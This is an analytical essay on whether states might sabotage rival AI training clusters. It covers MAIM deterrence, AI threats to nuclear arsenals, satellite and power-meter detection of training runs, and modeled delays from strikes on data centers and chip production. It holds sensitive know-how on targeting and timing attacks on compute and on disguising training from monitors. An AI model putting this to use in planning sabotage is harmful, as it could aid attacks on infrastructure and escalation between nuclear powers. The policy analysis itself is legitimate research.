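In the textbook case, a declining state ends its rival's threat by winning a war. A state that destroyed a training cluster would have to decide again whether to attack once its rival had rebuilt. A government might still prefer such a raid because it hopes to avoid a war.

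### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues based their argument for MAIM, published in March 2025, on two fears. If a rival develops superintelligence and keeps control of it, the rival may gain a monopoly on power. If the rival loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to intervene in either case.

The two fears have different remedies, however. A state that fears a monopoly can try to catch up, but this would not help a state that fears loss of control, because a second uncontrolled project is no safer than the first. Promises from the leader would not help either if the leader could not control its own system. A state with this fear would have to stop its rival's project and restrain its own. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough about loss of control to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself.

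The argument also depends on AI projects being easy to disrupt, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe they are. They describe an escalation ladder from espionage to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centers. A government could start near the bottom and escalate only if the rival continued. They conclude that states able to sabotage one another's AI projects will deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend against critics the same premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage that others could never overcome.

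Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a dynamic between states, not advocating attacks. But as Delaney notes, they also want governments to make the standoff more stable, because they consider it the safest available route to superintelligence. Someone could agree that states will behave this way and still reject the advice, for instance because a standoff maintained by threats of sabotage might itself start a war.

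Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the prediction separately. Delaney sees about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney sees about a 60 percent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the two gives a 42 percent chance that both would happen. The United States might still refuse to back down, which lowers Delaney's overall estimate for MAIM to about 25 percent. These are one analyst's personal judgments, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step toward it is fairly likely.

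Much of the doubt about the second claim comes from China's alternatives to attacking. China might expect to copy American advances or steal the finished model before the gap became dangerous, although with fewer chips it might not be able to use a stolen model as effectively. It would also have to fear retaliation. Cyberattacks between states are already common, but physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside normal behavior. Russia could have a stronger motive than China because it has little hope of competing in AI by other means.

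*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race for superintelligence also imply a greater risk of war between great powers. Racing makes sense if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and if states act rationally to survive. But a rational rival that also expects superintelligence to bring this advantage has a strong reason to stop the United States before it succeeds.

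### Could AI expose nuclear arsenals?

All of these arguments assume that the model will be decisive, or at least that a government believes it will be. For a nuclear-armed state, the most alarming possibility is that a rival could use AI to find its arsenal. A rival that could locate every submarine and mobile launcher could threaten a disarming strike, and its promise not to carry one out would be hard to believe.

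Pimpale describes what such a leader might build. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine within about 200 meters of the surface, but only in clear weather. These sightings would be temporary, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine after a satellite found it. The radar satellites could also search for launchers on land, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that escaped. Pimpale adds that greater accuracy would allow warheads with much smaller yields. This might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral restraint on striking.

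Very little of this is affordable today, so the forecast depends on AI cutting the cost of military hardware about tenfold. Pimpale supports this assumption with the financial accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration takes another 21 or 22 percent. Most of the work in both categories is office work, which AI might automate. But even if AI eliminated all of these costs, the companies' total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, because production and launch operations account for the remaining 31 to 51 percent. A tenfold reduction would also require production and launch costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

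Some of them could. Production includes engineers' salaries, and many components are expensive because a few customers pay for all the design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Military products also carry costs for paperwork and security clearances. Pimpale's forecast is therefore possible, but the companies' accounts support a much smaller saving than it requires.

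A lagging state could build more silos and submarines, but if Pimpale is right about costs, the leader might be able to counter each one for less than it cost to build. The lagging state could propose a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or military research by AI, but the leader would then have little reason to sign. It could also try to slow the leader's AI. Pimpale lists options ranging from disrupting supply chains to sabotaging training, but warns that physical attacks on data centers or researchers would probably start a war, and that even these measures would work only if the lagging state acted early. Once the leader had trained a capable enough AI, attacking training runs would no longer prevent the buildup. A state that believed all this might attack years before the first threatening satellite was in orbit.

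Fearon, whose 1995 article supplied much of the theory, doubts that AI would create this danger. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI would have to make possible either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense, and that neither is likely. A disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse it. An AI might improve the plan, but it could not reliably estimate the chance of success without data from earlier attempts. Hacking a rival's command systems would disable its weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the rival's government.

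The target would also respond. It could deploy decoys, isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks, and find ways to deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's navy couldn't reach them. Fearon attributes this idea to Andrew Lim.

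Fearon also objects to assuming that a hypothetical AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. Under that assumption, someone can always invent another threat with no defense, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Fearon would rather ask what even a superintelligence could not do. For example, it could not predict which of two attack routes a general would choose if the general decided by tossing a coin in private.

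The interceptors Pimpale describes would partly overcome Fearon's objection, since a leader with a good missile defense could tolerate a less thorough first strike. But nobody could test the defense against a full attack either, so combining it with a first strike would not give the leader the confidence it needs. Fearon's argument is weaker on timing, because a lagging state may have good countermeasures available and still fail to build them before the leader is ready. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds that a first strike succeeds against current forces, and that the resulting arms race would be costly and dangerous.

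### From capability to power

A model could also give a state a decisive advantage without affecting nuclear weapons, by making the state much richer and better armed. Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence limits this kind of advantage too. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win this auction even if its rival has more tanks or better AI.

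*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argues that a country that built AGI would not automatically become dominant. The country would first have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which CNAS thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. AGI would need to perform particular valuable tasks cheaply enough to be worth using instead of the alternatives.

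CNAS considers five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, more influence for one country over the world's information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and the political consequences of AGI. Only some of these would help the country that developed AGI first, since losing control of an AI or going through political upheaval could weaken that country.

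The need for conversion affects the commitment problem by slowing the shift in power. If a finished model took five years to change the military balance, the lagging state would have five years to copy it, strengthen its own forces or bargain. This weakens the case for treating the end of a training run as the last chance to act, but doesn't remove it, because a model that could speed up AI research might extend its owner's lead during those years. CNAS also allows that the arrival of AGI might not be a single event or visible to outsiders, in which case a government might not know whether its supposed last chance had passed.

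*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania research center Perry World House, similarly argues that AGI might make better and faster decisions than people but would still meet many of the battlefield obstacles that already make decisive victories rare in wars between great powers. Preventive attacks should therefore be unlikely, to the extent that policymakers agree.

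Fearon's reassurance would prevent a war only if the frightened government accepted it, and it may not. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. Fear of a disarming strike planned by AI could provoke an attack even if such a strike is a fantasy. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a government might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

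It is uncertain what China's leaders believe about AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. A skeptical government has less reason to attack an American training run, and if it turned out to be wrong, it might realize the danger too late for an attack to help.

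### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tried to work out when these pressures would lead to war. They later revised the paper, which RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four main variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the RAND version:

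- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the available preventive strategies are
- what those strategies cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands without fighting

An attack becomes likely only when several of these factors favor it. Suppose a government considers foreign domination and a general war equally bad. It assigns a 50 percent chance to each of three things: that the rival's model will be decisive, that the rival would then use it to dominate others, and that an attack would prevent this. The attack would lower the risk of domination by 12.5 percentage points. If it also created a 10 percent risk of general war, it would be barely worthwhile. If the government put the chance of a decisive model at 20 percent instead, the benefit would fall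 to 5 points, and attacking would be a mistake. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision can depend on a guess about a model that does not exist yet.

Burdette and Demelash think the risk of an attack is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a lagging state can expect to catch up and has less reason to use force. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warns that briefings that persuade politicians AI will transform the world might help them prepare for it, but might also make them more willing to attack.

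Burdette and Demelash then examined three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to military action. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but they judge an attack more likely if a state is trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent a rival from gaining one.

In MAIM's central case, the lagging state sabotages the leader. Burdette and Demelash consider a different case more likely, in which the leader already has AGI and attacks to stop the laggard from catching up. One plausible reason is that a government with AGI has seen what it can do, whereas a government trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast. Another is that the leader may be able to use AGI to make the attack more effective or to protect itself against retaliation. On the other hand, a state with a monopoly does not face domination by its rival, and if it were confident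 of staying ahead, it could tolerate the rival having a weaker model.

CNAS recommends that American policymakers hold an exercise to explore what might lead Washington to block a Chinese AGI project, and by what means. The aim is to prevent a Chinese monopoly, not to preserve an American one, and CNAS does not recommend an attack. According to press coverage, its report calls on Washington to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber or kinetic (physical) measures could keep China from developing AGI first.

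The exercise is one of nine recommendations, and several of the others assume that the two countries will have to accept each other's progress. CNAS wants channels for talking to China about AI, including the possible arrival of AGI. The two countries' leaders had already discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up such a channel. CNAS also wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This last recommendation makes sense only if a country that comes second still has time to catch up.

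## Could an attacker find the right clusters and know when to strike?

A government that wanted to stop a rival's decisive model would need to know where the rival's large clusters are, what work they are doing, and how close that work is to producing such a model. It could locate the clusters fairly well from public evidence, but learning what work they are doing usually takes access to the site or to people who work there. Even the rival's own engineers may not know how close they are to a decisive model.

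### Where is the compute?

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually visible from above. Researchers can therefore estimate a data center's compute from satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds sites mainly through news reports, company announcements and earlier research. Its analysts then count and measure the cooling units, work out how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the chips can draw. To convert power to compute, they usually assume the owner installed whatever chips it was buying at the time. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements.

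Epoch AI measures AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Its database started with 13 American data centers that held about 15 percent of the world total, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the database covered an estimated 44 percent with 86 sites, and by December 3 it covered 46 percent. The world total is estimated from chip sales, and the 90 percent confidence interval for the December share runs from 30 to 79 percent.

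At a single site, the power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so an estimate of 100 megawatts usually means the true figure is between about 70 and 140. Larger errors also happen. Epoch AI's analysts once misidentified a building's cooling equipment and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. They also warn that many data centers below 100 megawatts may escape notice and could together hold a significant amount of compute.

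The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are better for following construction at a known site than for discovering sites or monitoring finished ones. The photographs are also useful for checking what companies say. One developer announced in 2024 that a new data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later, it gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase alone, and the images fit the later date better.

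China's data center capacity is harder to measure. Published estimates of the total differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an article from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis. The article's own building-by-building count puts capacity at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, including data centers that do no AI work.

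In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's Horinger data center, one of China's largest for AI, with the world's largest, a SpaceX site in the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, or 7 percent of the SpaceX site's compute. Their 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of their estimate for the SpaceX site, so the gap is real although the Horinger figure is rough. They think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

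Some Chinese compute is outside China. Everlyn and colleagues expect the big Chinese cloud companies to be leasing almost 4 gigawatts of data center capacity abroad by 2029, and these companies also rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers. A government trying to stop a Chinese project might find part of it running in a neutral country or on American-owned chips. If the chips were American-owned, Washington could simply order the provider to cancel the contract.

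Electricity use offers another way to look for undeclared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests monitoring power grids, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. But the world has roughly 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and a determined state might generate the power off the grid.

Intelligence agencies presumably know more than Epoch AI, because they have better satellites than it can hire, as well as intercepted communications and human sources. A large cluster also stays in one place, unlike a missile on a truck. Still, an attacker can't prove from a list of known sites that a rival has no others.

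### Training or serving customers?

Cottier and Bye judged whether the Chinese buildings were operating by looking for signs such as moving fans and water vapor above the cooling towers. These signs show that chips are probably working, but not what they are computing. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same AI data center to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers.

Who is using a data center can also be secret. In 2026 xAI, which SpaceX now owns, agreed to rent an entire data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents to its competitor Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The building would have looked the same from above before and after the change of user. Epoch AI also estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.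 Much of the rest is probably used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate video, or run smaller companies' models.

Power use over time is a better clue to whether a data center is running training or inference. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady industrial load that keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Inference power use rises and falls with user demand over the day and the week. But a company could fill the quiet hours with other work, and experiments are less steady than a long training run, which Epoch AI attributes to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

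A power meter at the site could do much better. In most large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between computing, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for this rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still detected at least 87 percent of runs from a full day of readings.

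These results come entirely from simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. If an inspector treated each of a day's 288 five-minute periods separately, a site that never trained anything would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run by combining a day's readings. They designed the method for inspectors who can install a meter, which a government planning an attack could rarely do. An inspector also can't tell from the meter which model the chips are training or how good it will be.

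A missile silo raises fewer doubts of this kind. An attacker may not know whether a silo holds a missile or whether anyone intends to launch it, but the silo is part of a weapons system either way. Whether a cluster is a threat depends on how it is used, and its owner can change that by loading different software. Destroying the wrong silo would still reduce the enemy's forces or its room for them, while destroying the wrong cluster might only shut down a commercial service such as a chatbot.

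In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the same ambiguity makes AI a poor fit for traditional arms control. Nuclear technology has recognizable facilities and a narrow set of uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Distinguishing them would require intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that would make military AI recognizable. Such standards might work for finished military systems but would help less with a general-purpose model still in training, because its owner may not have decided how to use it.

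### How close is the rival?

MAIM requires states to notice when a rival's project becomes dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025) that they often would not. Chips, data centers and total compute are the easiest inputs to count, but Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much.

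Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on frontier models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The episode is good evidence that counting a rival's chips can lead to underestimating its models. It is weaker evidence that a decisive model could appear without warning, since R1 gave China no lasting lead and DeepSeek published the weights itself.

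Research leaves few traces that a satellite could detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less compute than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations depend on scale, so researchers who want to push the frontier eventually need a lot of chips.

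Monitoring compute is more useful for ruling out a threat than for confirming one. A country with very few chips probably can't train a frontier model, at least until algorithms improve enough to lower the requirement, but a country with many chips may be using them for other purposes, such as running video apps.

AI Frontiers gives three more reasons why observation could fail. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is spread over many organizations, with at least a dozen labs developing frontier models in the United States alone, some at several sites. Spying can itself cause a confrontation, because an agent who can monitor a lab's progress can usually also steal its methods, and the lab's government would have trouble telling which the agent intended.

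Arnold considers security at Western labs shockingly lax and expects Chinese labs to be much harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese companies publish their model weights. If Arnold is right, China would know more about American progress than the United States would know about Chinese progress, and the United States would be more likely to misjudge its rival. A government can also put out false information that understates its progress, but it risks looking more dangerous if its rival discovers the deception.

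### False alarms and missed warnings

Observers can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm about a project that isn't dangerous, which could lead to an unprovoked attack. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. A false negative is a failure to notice a dangerous project, perhaps because it relies on a new model design that foreign intelligence has missed. That could let a rival win the race unopposed.

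Suppose an intelligence agency assesses 1,000 foreign AI projects, 20 of which are close to producing a decisive model. It flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Of the 116 projects it flags, only 18 are dangerous. If the agency required stronger evidence, it might flag only 1 percent of the harmless projects but catch only half of the dangerous ones. About half of its alarms would then be correct, but it would miss ten dangerous projects. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare and the evidence is ambiguous.

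A real agency would not know its error rates, because nobody has built a decisive model for it to learn from. Engineers can test a missile-warning radar against their own missiles. If the radar raises a false alarm, no warheads arrive, so officials learn within the hour that it was false, unless a leader has already retaliated. A false alarm about AI could last for months. If the government attacked, it might never find out whether it had been right, because the attack would have kept the model from being finished.

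Arnold worries most about a frightened government with ambiguous evidence. It could wait for better information and risk permanent domination by its rival, or attack and risk retaliation. The worse it considers domination, the less evidence it will demand before attacking. In the example above, it might act on alarms that are wrong 84 percent of the time.

Kreps's own chapter in the volume attributes instability more to this kind of ambiguity than to AGI itself. It describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which governments know little about one another's capabilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten this period. Brundage's chapter treats speed itself as a danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. A race could also be fast but secret, which would shorten the ambiguous period but leave governments less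 time to check an alarm.

### Is there a last safe moment?

An attacker would ideally wait until it was sure the model would give its rival a decisive advantage, then strike while destroying the cluster could still prevent that. But it may not be sure until too late, because the best evidence of what a model can do comes from using it, and by then there may be copies of its weights elsewhere.

Public releases are a poor guide to when to strike, because labs keep some models private. A cluster that seems to be training a breakthrough model might be training the successor to one that the lab already uses privately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and with software that lets it act as an agent. A government that timed its attack to the end of the main training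 run could therefore be too early or too late.

Hendrycks and colleagues try to define the danger by an activity, intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development without people. A lab that reached this stage might pull far ahead of its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja consider recursion a useful red line, a threshold that would justify sabotage, and say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to respond.

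Whether it would leave enough time depends on how quickly a government can act. Suppose a government needs eight weeks to detect a recursion and confirm the evidence, and four more to decide on an attack and prepare it. The attack would be ready nine months early if the recursion took a year to produce a decisive model, but two weeks late if the recursion took ten weeks. MIRI notes that some people find such a fast recursion plausible, and considers this stage about the latest at which a government could respond.

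It may also be hard to tell when a recursion has started. Scher reports that frontier AI companies are already working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs, though people are still important. If AI did a third of a lab's research this year, half next year and nearly all of it the year after, there would be no clear day when the recursion began. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which a state moves toward a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. Progress is also general, so a lab that trains a better programming model for its customers will probably end up with a model that is better at AI research too.

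There might be a last safe moment to attack, after which an attack would no longer work. But governments would not know when it was, and it would differ between labs. A government determined not to miss it would have to act on an early estimate, when it would have the least evidence that the project was dangerous. Waiting for strong evidence would carry a real risk of acting too late.

### Espionage, inspection and verification

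Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defense of their proposal, but it leaves a government considering an attack just as uncertain. They also reply that states can improve their visibility. Espionage against AI labs is fairly easy while the labs' security is weak, and rivals could later agree to share information and admit inspectors.

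Human sources are probably the best way to learn what a cluster is doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) observes that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would probably involve many people, including researchers, hardware suppliers and cooling technicians, any of whom might reveal it. Scher warns that there may be fewer human sources as AI systems take over research, because these systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

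*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states willing to cooperate to check how rivals use thousands of chips over several months. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well these methods would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

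Inspectors also need permission to enter. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. An AI agreement could instead station inspectors permanently at the most important labs, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. A government that feared an attack might refuse to host them, since inspectors who learn which clusters matter most could tell an attacker.

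Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, since a state can make the threat credible only if it can detect that its rival has crossed the red line, and it wants inspections because it can't. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in large data centers. That line would be easier to monitor, but it would also forbid much ordinary computing, and a government that used force to uphold it would be attacking projects years before anyone could show that they were dangerous.

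Inspections could be most useful for establishing what known clusters are doing, and could give some assurance that there are no hidden ones. They would be less useful for judging how close a project is to a decisive model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors might confirm that a model's training stayed below a compute limit without knowing whether the limit prevents the danger. A spy with a lab's internal test results could better judge how close the project is, but could learn only what the lab itself knows. MIRI points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at specific tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

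## How much delay would destroying compute buy?

An attack that destroyed 384 of 400 missile silos could still be a disaster for the attacker, because the victim could launch the missiles in the other 16. A rival that lost the same share of its AI chips could not retaliate with the rest, but it could still train its decisive model later. The success of an attack on compute therefore depends on how long it delays that model, not on the share of chips it destroys.

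The delay an attacker needs depends on why it attacks. A lagging state that fears a rival's monopoly needs enough time to catch up or to protect its nuclear forces. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it causes a delay of at least six months. Six months would help a country that is three months behind its rival much more than one that is three years behind. A government that fears a superintelligence would be impossible to control would want time for safety research, but nobody knows how much.

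An attacker would also have to be fairly sure of getting the delay. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the victim could rebuild its data centers or move training to others, so the result is much harder to predict than that of a nuclear strike on a city. They argue that a government with little confidence that its attack would work cannot credibly threaten it.

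### Effective compute

Counting chips is not enough to estimate a delay, because developers also keep learning to do more with the chips they have. Forecasters combine the two kinds of progress in a quantity they call effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method halves the computation required to reach the same performance, algorithmic efficiency doubles, and so does the effective compute of existing chips. Most of these improvements are small, like cleaner training data, but a few are large, like the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots.

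The idea comes from attempts to predict when AI would match people. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their predictions on how many operations per second the human brain performs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain. Cotra converted expected progress in algorithms into equivalent extra compute and got a median date of 2050 for AGI.

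In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson then used effective compute to estimate how fast AI might improve once it was useful. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do a fifth of them, measured by economic value. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organization Forethought, estimates that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years.

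The growth rate also gives a rough way to convert lost compute into lost time. If effective compute normally grows by a factor g each year, and something cuts it by a factor L, then getting back to the old level at the old growth rate takes this many years:

delay = log L / log g

If growth is tenfold a year, losing 90 percent of its compute sets the victim back one year. The formula leaves out two effects. Losing the chips also slows future growth, because they would have helped researchers find better algorithms. But chip factories will keep delivering new chips, so the victim may recover faster than its usual growth rate suggests.

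### A model of attacks on American and Chinese compute

One modeling study tries to account for both effects. It sets a target amount of effective compute for each of two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project: an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and a superintelligence. It then projects how much compute the United States and China will have, using a forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on each country's clusters. It uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to link compute to better algorithms. Labs use chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research, so a country that loses chips also makes slower progress on software.

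To estimate the effect of an attack, the modeler removes some of a country's compute from the projection and calculates how much later the country reaches each milestone. The scenarios differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also attacks chip production, whether it attacks once or repeatedly, and how the country uses its remaining chips.

A single attack on existing data centers causes very little delay, even if it destroys 90 percent of a country's compute. An attack on chip production alone can cause a delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it comes before the country has installed most of the chips it will need. Attacking both data centers and chip production at once adds little to the longest possible delay, but the attack can come later and still be effective. A sustained attack works best, with the attacker destroying 90 percent of the country's compute and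 then, every month, 90 percent of whatever the country adds.

The study estimates that extensive attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is no more than three years in any scenario. Lighter attacks would cause much less than a year of delay.

A slowdown of several years would require attacking several dozen sites, many on the territory of a nuclear power, while keeping the war limited. The modeler expects this to be enormously difficult for the United States and close to infeasible for China, which would have more sites to attack and armed forces less able to operate far from home. China's AI projects also rely heavily on imported chips, so attacking the production that supplies American companies would hurt Chinese ones too.

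### Why one-time losses wash out

A single attack buys little delay because a country's total compute is growing so fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it triples every year. The chips the country owns today will make up a third of its total in one year and a ninth in two. Most of the compute for a model two years away doesn't exist yet, so an attacker can't destroy it today and can only try to stop the country from getting it.

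By contrast, a country that lost most of its missile silos would not expect to have several times as many two years later, and the war would probably be over by then anyway.

A sustained attack prevents the washout by removing new chips as they arrive. It also benefits from the way research speed depends on compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, go about five times as fast. Speed therefore rises roughly with compute to the power of 0.7. If the same relationship holds as compute is removed, a project with half its compute would keep about 60 percent of its speed, and a project with a tenth would keep 20 percent. Going from a tenth to a hundredth would slow it by another factor of five. The last few percent of a country's compute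 therefore support much more research than their share suggests, and an attacker that spares them leaves the country with a working research program.

But an attacker that wants to remove new chips every month is fighting a long war, which the modeler notes would make it much harder to negotiate peace later. Such a campaign is also very different from the quick, limited raid that a government might hope to present as an alternative to war.

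Forethought raises the same replacement problem in a critique of a proposed treaty. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country puts its data centers where the other could destroy them in response to a violation. Forethought objects that a country could quickly rebuild its data centers if its chip factories and large robot workforce survived. The other side would also have to destroy the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, and Forethought doubts that any government would do that.

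### Pooling the surviving compute

The victim does not have to wait for new chips, because most of a country's compute is not used for its most advanced model. A government that cared enough about the leading project could reassign chips to it from other uses.

In the study, pooling means that the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the surviving compute and of everything the country builds afterwards. The company stops serving customers and uses all of this compute for AI research and development. Pooling nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip production. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime, in which case the attack speeds up the project it was meant to stop.

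The study assumes that customers normally use 37 percent of the leading lab's compute. If the lab had a quarter of its country's chips (an invented figure), it would have about 16 percent of the national total left for research. The country could lose 80 percent of its chips and still have more than that for research, if 90 percent of the surviving chips were used for it.

However, pooling would probably be harder than it is in the model, where the transfer happens in the same month as the attack. A real government would have to find the surviving chips, take them from the companies using them, and get them working together on one project, which could be hard if they were scattered over many sites. These steps would make the delay longer than the model's estimate.

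Another problem is that the study compares a country that was attacked and then pooled its compute with one that was never attacked and never pooled. The modeler expects that the fears that might lead to an attack would also push governments toward nationalizing compute. If the victim had already pooled its chips, or was about to, pooling could not make up the loss. The attack would then achieve most of the delay that the study predicts without pooling. The delay an attacker can expect therefore depends heavily on whether the rival's compute is still spread among commercial users.

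### Early attacks and late attacks

Timing affects the delay as much as the size of the attack does. Early on, a rival has fewer large clusters and most of the chips it will need have not been made, so disrupting production can set it back years. Later, the rival has installed most of the chips it needs, and AI-run research may also be improving its algorithms so quickly that it soon needs fewer chips for the same result.

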